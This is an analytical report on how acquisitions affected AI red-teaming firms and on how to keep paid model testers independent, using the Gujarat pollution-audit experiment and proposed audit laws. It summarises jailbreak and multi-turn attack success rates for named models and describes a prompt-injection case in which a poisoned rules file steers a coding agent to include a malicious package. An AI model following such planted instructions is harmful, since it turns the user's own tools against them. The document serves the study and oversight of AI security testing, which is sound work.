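The first attack study to attract wide attention after the sale tested R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, in January 2025. Singer, Karbasi and colleagues randomly chose 50 requests from HarmBench, a public set of 400 harmful requests, and ran an automated jailbreak search on each. The search found a working prompt for each of the 50, at a total cost of less than $50. It succeeded on 26% of requests with OpenAI's o1 and on 36% to 96% with the other models, according to SecurityWeek.

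R1 did worst, but perhaps not by much. A model that complies with 94% of such requests would still comply with all 50 about one time in 22, so the test cannot reliably distinguish R1 from the model at 96%. The perfect score still made headlines, such as *Researchers say they had a ‘100% attack success rate’ on jailbreak attempts* (Dyos, 2025).

Singer and colleagues suggested that DeepSeek's cheap training methods may have damaged the model's safety. Their test could not show this, because they had no version of R1 trained another way for comparison. One reader commented under their post that DeepSeek may have put little or no emphasis on safety, which seems at least as likely. Singer and colleagues also recommended that companies buy third-party guardrails, which Cisco sells.

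On 4 February, the same six researchers released *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time* (Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), a paper on the method behind such tests. They again broke DeepSeek's model on every request, and this time reached a 56% success rate on OpenAI's o1-preview by trying several prompts developed on other models. The first post alone would have made OpenAI's model look about twice as resistant as this result suggests. They published their code, so others could check and use the method.

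This is the kind of attack research Robust Intelligence did as a startup, and it names a leading American developer's closed model. But Sabbaghi did most of the work as an intern at Robust Intelligence, and some of it may have begun before Cisco took over.

### Broader tests under Cisco

The next two large studies came 14 and 20 months after the sale. Neither names Singer, Oshiba or Anderson as an author, though Cisco (2026) lists Robust Intelligence among the former employers of its AI security team.

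In *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (November 2025), Chang, Conley and colleagues tested eight open models. They sent each model 1,024 single prompts, then had an attacker model hold longer conversations in which it could rephrase a refused request or build up to it gradually. On average, 13.1% of the single prompts succeeded, compared with 64.2% of the conversational attacks. Conversational attacks succeeded most often against Mistral's model (92.8%) and least often against a small Google model (25.9%).

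Chang and colleagues wrote that conversations raised the success rate by a factor of two to ten. Their table shows a range of about 1.7 to 8.5, which is still a large effect. They credited Google's good result to its attention to safety. But Google's model has only 1 billion parameters, compared with 70 billion for Meta's, and may simply be too small to follow a long manipulation.

A follow-up dated 27 May 2026, *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026), tested 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. It used 2,006 single prompts for each model and 6,986 conversational attacks in total. The table shows six of the 15 models.

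| Model | Developer | Single prompts that succeeded | Conversational attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | xAI | 24.0% | 43.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | xAI | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.1% | 7.9% |

The percentages in the last column are per attack, and conversations averaged almost five attacks each, so a persistent attacker would succeed more often than the percentages suggest. Amazon's three models all resisted conversations better than single prompts, the reverse of the usual result. The two sets of attacks may not have been equally hard, in which case the difference between a model's two scores is not due to persistence alone.

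The most useful comparison for a buyer is between the two versions of Grok, with and without reasoning, a setting that lets the model work through a problem before it answers. Turning reasoning on halved the success rate of conversational attacks. A company that chose the faster setting to save money might not realize that it also made the model easier to attack this way.

Both studies mostly measure how well existing attack strategies such as role play and gradual escalation work, and neither introduces a new one. The 2025 tests ran on Cisco's own testing product. Cisco's researchers cover far more models than Robust Intelligence did, but these studies give other attack researchers less to build on than TAP or the paper on poisoned datasets.

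### Cisco's partners among the targets

The order of these studies could suggest that Cisco was harder on foreign and open models. It first devoted a publication to a single Chinese model, then covered eight open models, and did not fully test the leading closed models until May 2026.

The results do not support that suspicion very well. Four of the eight open models came from American developers, and Meta's did slightly worse in conversation than Alibaba's (87.0% against 86.2%). In the closed-model study, 13 of the 15 models came from companies that were working with Cisco by the end of 2026.

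Some of those ties already existed when Conley and Chang published. On 7 April 2026, Cisco joined Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic lets a group of companies use its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview to find security flaws in software. Google and Amazon's cloud business were also members, according to Network World's *Cisco joins Anthropic’s multivendor effort to secure AI software* (2026). Seven weeks later, Cisco published a report with "collapse" in its title that included five Anthropic models and gave Google the second-worst score in conversation. After that report, on 23 November, Cisco (2026) announced a joint open-source project with OpenAI to make computer infrastructure safer, so a future study of OpenAI's models would better test whether that partnership matters.

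Convenience explains much of the order. Researchers can download an open model and attack it on their own machines without a developer suspending their account. R1 was also the most talked-about model in the world the week Cisco tested it, which is reason enough for a company with a new security product to choose it.

Cisco has little commercial reason to protect these developers' reputations, because bad news about a popular model helps it sell guardrails. Chang and colleagues openly say their findings are meant to highlight "the value of professional AI security solutions". Neither study reports a failure of Cisco's own guardrail, which would be a more surprising result.

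Cisco's partnership with Anthropic may affect what it can say about models that are not on sale. All 15 models in the 2026 study were available to ordinary customers. The study did not include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given Cisco to look for flaws in other software. Access for that purpose does not include permission to attack the model and publish the results.

### Lakera's agent benchmark

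Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues published *Breaking Agent Backbones*, Lakera's main research paper since its sale, in October 2025, a month after Check Point announced the purchase. The paper examines how much an agent's security depends on the language model inside it. The team included Lakera co-founder Mateo Rojas-Carulla and two researchers from the UK AI Security Institute.

Testing a whole agent is slow, so the researchers tested only the moment when an attack could take effect, which they call a threat snapshot. In one example, a coding assistant is about to write a program after reading a file of rules, and an attacker has added a line to that file telling it to include a malicious package. The researchers give the model everything that would be in the agent's context at that point, including the attacker's line, and score its next output from 0 to 1 for how close it comes to what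 the attacker wanted.

The benchmark, called b³, has ten such agents with three levels of defence, making 30 snapshots. To get attacks, Lakera recruited 947 players for a trial version of its Gandalf game built around the same agents. They wrote 194,331 different attacks, of which 10,935 succeeded. The researchers then resubmitted the successful ones to the seven models used in the game and kept the best 210, or 21 for each agent. Every model in the benchmark faces those 21 attacks at all three levels, five times each:

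10 agents × 3 levels × 21 attacks × 5 runs = 3,150 scores

A model's vulnerability score is the average of these, and lower is better. Attacks that come close to succeeding also count toward the score, so a score of 0.34 doesn't mean that 34% of attacks succeeded.

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most secure of the 34 models. Turning on reasoning made most models safer, except for the very smallest, and it also made Grok safer in Cisco's tests. Larger models were not reliably safer than smaller ones from the same developer. Closed models were generally more secure than open ones, though Bazinska and colleagues point out that developers may run closed models behind extra guardrails, while the open models had none. The best open model, Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 0.34, better than OpenAI's GPT-5.1 with reasoning turned off.

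Newer models may have had an advantage because nobody adjusted the attacks for them. The players had attacked seven models from early 2025 or before, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Someone who spent a week on Claude Haiku 4.5 alone would presumably find better attacks against it. This problem affects the finding about reasoning less, since that finding compares each model with itself.

Check Point's purchase does not seem to have changed which developers the team was willing to name. The players must have done their work before the sale closed, but the researchers kept working afterwards. They tested GPT-5.1, which OpenAI released in November 2025, and the paper gives a Check Point contact address.

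Lakera made the benchmark's code public as part of the UK institute's collection of tests, so other people can run it even if Check Point loses interest. However, it withheld the 210 strongest attacks, which have an average score of 0.56, compared with 0.18 for those it released. This keeps the strongest attacks from criminals and makes it harder for developers to train on the test, but it also makes every model look safer on the public version than in Lakera's own results. Bazinska and colleagues planned to contact all the affected developers before the release so they could fix their models.

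The research centre that Check Point planned around Lakera is also meant to integrate AI security across Check Point's products, according to ITPro's *Check Point buys Lakera to secure the full enterprise AI lifecycle*. That work could easily take staff away from research. The game Gandalf seems more likely to continue than the research, since Check Point says it keeps Lakera's defences up to date, and closing it would cut off a supply of new attacks.

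### Free tools from Protect AI and Promptfoo

Protect AI mattered to outside researchers mainly for its tools. Its platform huntr pays people who report flaws in AI software, ModelScan checks model files for malicious code, and LLM Guard screens a language model's inputs and outputs. All three were available before Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of the company in July 2025.

Researchers have kept using the free software. Nasr and colleagues tested Protect AI's detector, which LLM Guard uses, in a paper that October, and Qin and colleagues tested ModelScan in 2026.

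Free software can remain available long after its makers stop working on it. If nobody adds to ModelScan's list of dangerous functions, the scanner will miss new ones that attackers find. Palo Alto Networks also sells model scanning, so improving the free version gives customers less reason to pay. Huntr is in a better position because its bounty hunters' reports can improve the product the company sells.

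OpenAI promised in March 2026 to keep developing Promptfoo's open-source project with the firm's team, led by Ian Webster and Michael D'Angelo. It did not say how much work the free version would get compared with the version built into OpenAI's own platform, or whether Promptfoo would still publish tests of rival models.

In August 2026, Promptfoo's website still carried a database of weaknesses in AI models. One entry, *Pervasive Multi-turn Jailbreaks*, gives the jailbreak success rates for Mistral's and Alibaba's models from Cisco research by Chang and colleagues. The entry is weak evidence of Promptfoo's neutrality, since OpenAI is unlikely to object to bad results for its competitors. A new test by Promptfoo's own staff in which an OpenAI model did badly would be better evidence.

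### Haize Labs under Beacon

Leonard Tang is now Beacon's vice president of AI research, and his co-founder Steve Li moved with him, according to Dina. The first of their group's four priorities is to build AI infrastructure that Beacon can reuse across the software companies it owns. This is very different from Haize Labs' work in 2024, when it used random codes to jailbreak Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team may still attack models to make Beacon's products reliable, but it no longer needs to impress frontier labs by publishing its findings.

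The sale was less than three months ago, so a lack of new papers would be weak evidence that attack research has stopped. Tang's new job is stronger evidence, because running an AI system for all of Beacon's companies would leave most people little time for such research.

### Before and after

| Firm | Attack research before the sale | What its people or their new colleagues have done since | Public tools |
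|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | New attacks, including TAP | One new attack method, then large tests of named models | Attack code from 2025; Cisco also runs a public ranking of models |
| Lakera | Gandalf and studies based on it | Agent benchmark, largely prepared before the sale | Benchmark code, without the best attacks |
| Protect AI | Reports of flaws in AI software and model files | Moved into Palo Alto Networks' Prisma AIRS product | ModelScan still in use in 2026 |
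| Promptfoo | Automated tests of many developers' models | Building tests into OpenAI's platform | OpenAI promised to continue the open-source project |
| Haize Labs | Attacks on named closed models | Making AI reliable for Beacon's companies | None announced |

The clearest change at Robust Intelligence is that its best-known researchers now manage engineering or build defensive tools, while other people at Cisco do the attack research and publish the tests. Cisco has also released free software, such as DefenseClaw, which is mainly for defenders. It scans AI agents for vulnerabilities, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco debuts new AI agent security features, open-source DefenseClaw tool* (2026).

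The sale may not have caused these changes. Founders of independent firms also end up managing, as Fredrikson does at Gray Swan. Gray Swan has not been bought, but its work has shifted in a similar direction to Cisco's, from inventing attacks such as the 2023 suffixes to ranking dozens of models on a public website. Buyers of AI want to know which model is safer, and a ranking is more useful for that than a new attack. New attacks also became harder to invent as developers improved their models, so a team that was publishing one a year in 2023 might have slowed down under any owner.

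Most of the share awards that Palo Alto Networks gave Protect AI's employees were for future work, and employees who leave early usually forfeit such awards. Researchers who are unhappy under a new owner may therefore wait two or three years before leaving, so early staff lists are a poor guide to how many will stay.

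## What makes a paid tester independent

A startup that isn't acquired still needs income, and whoever provides it may influence what its testers report. The best causal evidence on this comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. The AI auditing paper *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites this evidence in arguing that companies should ideally neither choose nor directly pay their own auditors.

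### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Each factory picks and pays a private auditor, whose readings go to the state's pollution regulator. The rules look strict on paper. Auditors need a certificate, which they must renew every two years and can lose for filing false reports, and no audit firm may work for the same factory more than three years in a row.

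*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that the audit system hardly worked. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory, cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors evidently reported readings they had not taken.

With the regulator's help, the researchers ran an experiment on all 473 factories that the scheme covered in two industrial regions, randomly placing about half under new rules for 2009 and 2010. They assigned each of these factories an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a common fund. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically ten days later. In the second year, pay also depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best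 matched the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the worst quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but repeat checks found that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a factory was within the limit. The new rules cut these false readings by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones. But auditors under the new rules still reported that 39% of factories were just below the particle limit, while repeat checks found that only 14% were.

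The factories then polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest ones, and the share of readings within the limits barely changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator, which threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases just above the limit. More honest reports therefore reduced pollution mainly where a bad report was likely to bring a severe penalty.

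The experiment tested the new rules as a package, so it cannot show which part mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They also expected the parts to depend on one another. Without checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and still invent the readings, and a reputation for leniency would still attract customers if auditors were checked but not randomly assigned.

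### What carries over to AI testing

Choosing testers at random and paying them from a common fund would work much the same way for AI. A firm that cannot lose its next contract over a harsh report has less reason to go easy on the developer when it picks attack goals or decides what counts as a successful attack.

Repeat checks are harder to copy in AI red-teaming. Two competent engineers should measure the same concentration of particles in a chimney, but two honest red teams may get different results because one is more skilled. If the second team breaks a model that the first did not, the first may have been lenient, unlucky or worse at the job. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI regulator could have a developer train three hidden flaws into the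 copy of its model that it gives to testers. A team that reported none of them would have a problem with its honesty or its skill, and a buyer would want to know about either.

The AI industry also has few developers to test. In Gujarat, an audit team could take on up to 15 factories a year. If each of 15 audits had an independent 20% chance of a repeat check, the team would have about a 96% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁵) of facing at least one. A firm that tests two major AI models a year would have only a 36% chance at the same rate. The regulator would have to repeat about four in five of the firm's tests to match the audit team's chance.

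Gujarat's auditors invented readings, but nothing comparable has come to light about the AI testing firms. The concern with these firms is that a lab can narrow the scope of a test, keep a finding secret or hire a different tester next time. Changing who pays would deal with only the last of these.

Private vehicle-testing stations with more opportunities to sell other services were more likely to pass cars that broke emissions limits, according to a study cited by Raji and colleagues. Another study, of nearly 17,000 supplier audits, found that inspectors were more lenient with companies they had inspected before. An AI testing firm has both problems if it tests a lab's models year after year and hopes to sell the lab guardrails or something else.

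### Access and legal cover

Independent payment is of little use to a tester who cannot access the model. The safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues proposed separates the promise not to sue researchers from the promise not to ban them. The promise not to sue covers only researchers who follow the usual practices for disclosing flaws. A researcher with only protection from lawsuits could still lose access halfway through a study. Losing access matters more now that outsiders usually have to search for attacks on a closed model directly.

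Longpre and colleagues considered the most important condition to be that the company should not be the only judge of good faith. In 2024 Meta and Anthropic both reserved that decision for themselves. A promise on those terms is weakest after an embarrassing finding, when a researcher most needs it. Under HackerOne's newer framework, a researcher still depends on the developer to join and to define what it authorises. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a 2025 paper by Longpre and another group of researchers, also proposed standard flaw reports and a shared system for sending them to every affected developer, since one attack often works on several models.

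Technology companies have threatened outside investigators with legal action. Raji and colleagues report that Facebook sent a cease-and-desist letter to New York University researchers who were studying its advertising, and that Instagram threatened the German group AlgorithmWatch. A startup with a few dozen employees may be no more able to afford a lawsuit than a university, and its investors may have less patience for one.

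A safe harbour covers attacks on products that are already public but does not give anyone access to an unreleased model. By contrast, all 13 audit systems that Raji and colleagues surveyed in other fields, from nursing homes to company accounts, give auditors some way to see confidential information.

Outsiders with ordinary accounts do have one advantage over invited testers, because a developer cannot prepare for a tester it doesn't know about. A study of 205 English hospitals, also cited by Raji and colleagues, found that patients rated the wards cleaner during inspection periods. A firm with privileged access could therefore repeat some of its attacks through an anonymous subscription to check that the model it tested behaves like the one customers use.

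### Governments, pooled funds and donors

Governments are the most obvious buyers of tests other than the labs. The UK AI Security Institute tests models itself and pays for outside work. It sponsored Gray Swan's 2025 agent contest and gave a grant to the researchers who compared guardrails in *BELLS-O*. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which was called AISI until 2025, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*.

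Most proposals for compulsory testing rely on private firms instead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that there are only about five frontier labs and argues that government testers could be faster and more independent than a private market built from nothing. But CAISI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release. Public money does not guarantee access either. In September, the UK institute reportedly faced exclusion from tests of two labs' new models.

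Raji and colleagues favour having a regulator or accreditation body choose the auditor, or paying auditors from a central fund. They also recommend an oversight board that could discipline bad auditors and bar them from selling other services to the companies they audit. They model this board on the one the United States created to supervise financial auditors after the accounting scandal at the energy company Enron.

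In an invented example, six developers each pay $4 million a year into a fund, for a total of $24 million. The board spends all of it on tests at $1.6 million each, randomly assigning testers to 12 major releases and having other teams repeat three of the tests. Repeating four tests in five, as the comparison with Gujarat suggests, would raise each developer's share to almost $6 million, which any frontier lab could afford. Agreeing on who sits on the board would be harder than raising the money, because the developers would have strong opinions about it.

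Donors pay for much of the work at non-profits such as FAR.AI and Transluce. A donor can drop a tester as easily as a lab can, but usually gains nothing from a result that flatters the lab. Transluce's unpaid project at OpenAI shows that a non-profit can do at least a short project inside a lab without a fee. Non-profits also have interests of their own. FAR.AI was among the groups that signed a September letter to the Senate asking for mandatory, independent audits, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). A law requiring them would create a lot of work for organisations like FAR.AI, which may or may not have influenced its decision to sign.

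### Limits on vetoes and delay

A tester with independent funding and good access can still produce findings that nobody else sees. Raji and colleagues give the example of HireVue, which sells software for assessing job applicants. The company commissioned an audit, had its public relations staff handle the publicity, and required readers of the results to sign a nondisclosure agreement first.

The European Union's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI sets some of the clearest limits on a developer's control over independent evaluators. The limits apply to evaluators who receive access to a model to look for severe risks after its release. The developer may not block or delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days after learning of them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. The developer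 also may not retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, or train on their test inputs without permission.

Under a similar rule, Plover, the imaginary startup whose customer kept extending the delay on 11 unfixed flaws, could have published them after thirty business days, or about six weeks. The limit would also give the lab a reason to fix the flaws quickly. The exception for dangerous findings is reasonable but could become a loophole, since the developer decides first whether publication is too risky.

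A finding can have an effect without being published. Of the ten third-party audit systems that Raji and colleagues compared, only three require public disclosure. Gujarat's audit reports went to a regulator that could close a factory, and the dirtiest factories cut their pollution. An unpublished report to an official who can stop a release may do more good than a public one that the developer can ignore, although other researchers can't learn about the attack from it.

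### What the rules demand

The EU's code also requires developers to have independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models. The two main exceptions are for a model at least as safe as one already evaluated, and for a developer that cannot find a qualified evaluator after a genuine early search. The second exception may matter a good deal when testers are scarce. The developer appoints the evaluator, as Gujarat's factories did. Signing the code is voluntary, but it is a recognised way to comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025, and Meta refused.

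On 3 December 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The deadline is part of an accord they signed with President Trump on 29 September. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and has no penalties for missing a date, according to Faisal's *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (2026). Each company hires its own auditor, and with less than four weeks to do it, most will probably choose a firm they already know.

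Congress is considering three broader measures, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare. None is law.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Who would test | Government's power over the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | In force, but nonbinding | Auditors that the companies hire | No penalties for missing the deadline |
| FRONTIER Act | Revised bill from Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent verification organisations | Could block dangerous models, but would set no binding safety standards |
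| MONITOR Act | Bill from Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Would have to approve a model before release |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft with one Republican backer | Government evaluators inside the companies | Could block release; most other measures would start after 18 months |

The earlier version of the FRONTIER Act contains detailed rules on conflicts of interest (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It went to House committees on 23 July (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Under this version, a Commerce Department official would license private verification organisations. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and report where their money came from. The licensed organisations would assess only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

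A larger group of developers would need a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. A developer could choose and pay its auditor, but neither could have a financial interest in the other. This rule would stop OpenAI from hiring Promptfoo once it owned the firm, and would probably stop Microsoft from hiring HiddenLayer while Microsoft's venture fund holds a stake. It would not clearly stop OpenAI from hiring Gray Swan, because Zico Kolter's ties to both companies do not give either one a financial interest in the other. The broader licensing test might exclude Gray Swan because labs are among its main customers, depending on how the official defined independence from the industry.

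Supporters of the bill believe competition will keep verifiers honest. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that competing firms will improve their methods, and that the government can revoke a firm's licence if its work proves unsound. King, a researcher at the Foundation for American Innovation, prefers licensing organisations to writing technical standards into law because licensing is more flexible.

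Gujarat's experience gives reason to doubt this argument. Its auditors competed and could lose their certificates for false reports, but competition lowered the price of audits, and the threat did little because the regulator seldom checked their readings. The July bill has a stronger penalty, since a verifier could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate protection. It could keep the licence if it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored, which gives it a good reason to report problems. But the penalty still depends on somebody discovering the weakness. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Such events are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep its licence for years unless other teams regularly repeated its tests.

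The labs have taken different positions on these proposals. CBS News reported in September that OpenAI supports required third-party reviews (*OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Anthropic circulated its own draft, which Hashim judged much weaker than the FRONTIER Act (*Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, 2026). Anthropic's draft would not require evaluators to have a licence, according to The Next Web. California, New York and Illinois already have laws, which the AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes as centred on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

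### Scarce testers and public money

Strict independence rules could exclude the best testers. Skilled attackers are scarce, and many of the strongest have worked for an AI lab, sold to one, or hope to do either. Barring all of them could leave the testing to teams that often find nothing.

A successful attack is evidence no matter who found it, because someone else can repeat it, several times if the result varies. A report that a model resisted every attack requires much more trust, because readers cannot see how hard the testers tried. A regulator could therefore accept attacks from anyone, including experts with conflicts of interest such as the labs' suppliers and former employees, and reserve strict independence rules for whoever signs the conclusion that a model is safe enough.

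Changing testers often could also waste expertise. Raji and colleagues found mixed evidence on compulsory rotation, because auditors who stay longer understand the company better but also become more lenient. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year where a client's business takes time to learn. Longer assignments probably suit frontier labs, where a new team may spend weeks learning the internal tools before it finds anything.

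The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that developers are concerned audits would expose trade secrets. Licensed testers with a duty of confidentiality would reduce that risk, but a lab could reasonably worry about a tester that also works for its competitors.

Government testers face political pressure instead. The Washington Examiner notes that the Commerce Secretary created CAISI and that no statute protects it, so a later secretary could presumably close it or change its purpose. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes a June draft that would put CAISI into law and have the Commerce Secretary appoint its director. Because the Commerce Department also promotes American business, a director who wanted to keep the job might find it easier to publish bad results about a Chinese model than about an American model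 shortly before its release.

Public testers can also ask the wrong questions even when no one is pressuring them. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, the agency that houses CAISI, tested commercial face-recognition systems for years without measuring whether they worked equally well for different groups. Raji and colleagues credit an outside study, *Gender Shades*, with changing that. When the agency made the comparison in 2019, it found that some systems were up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.
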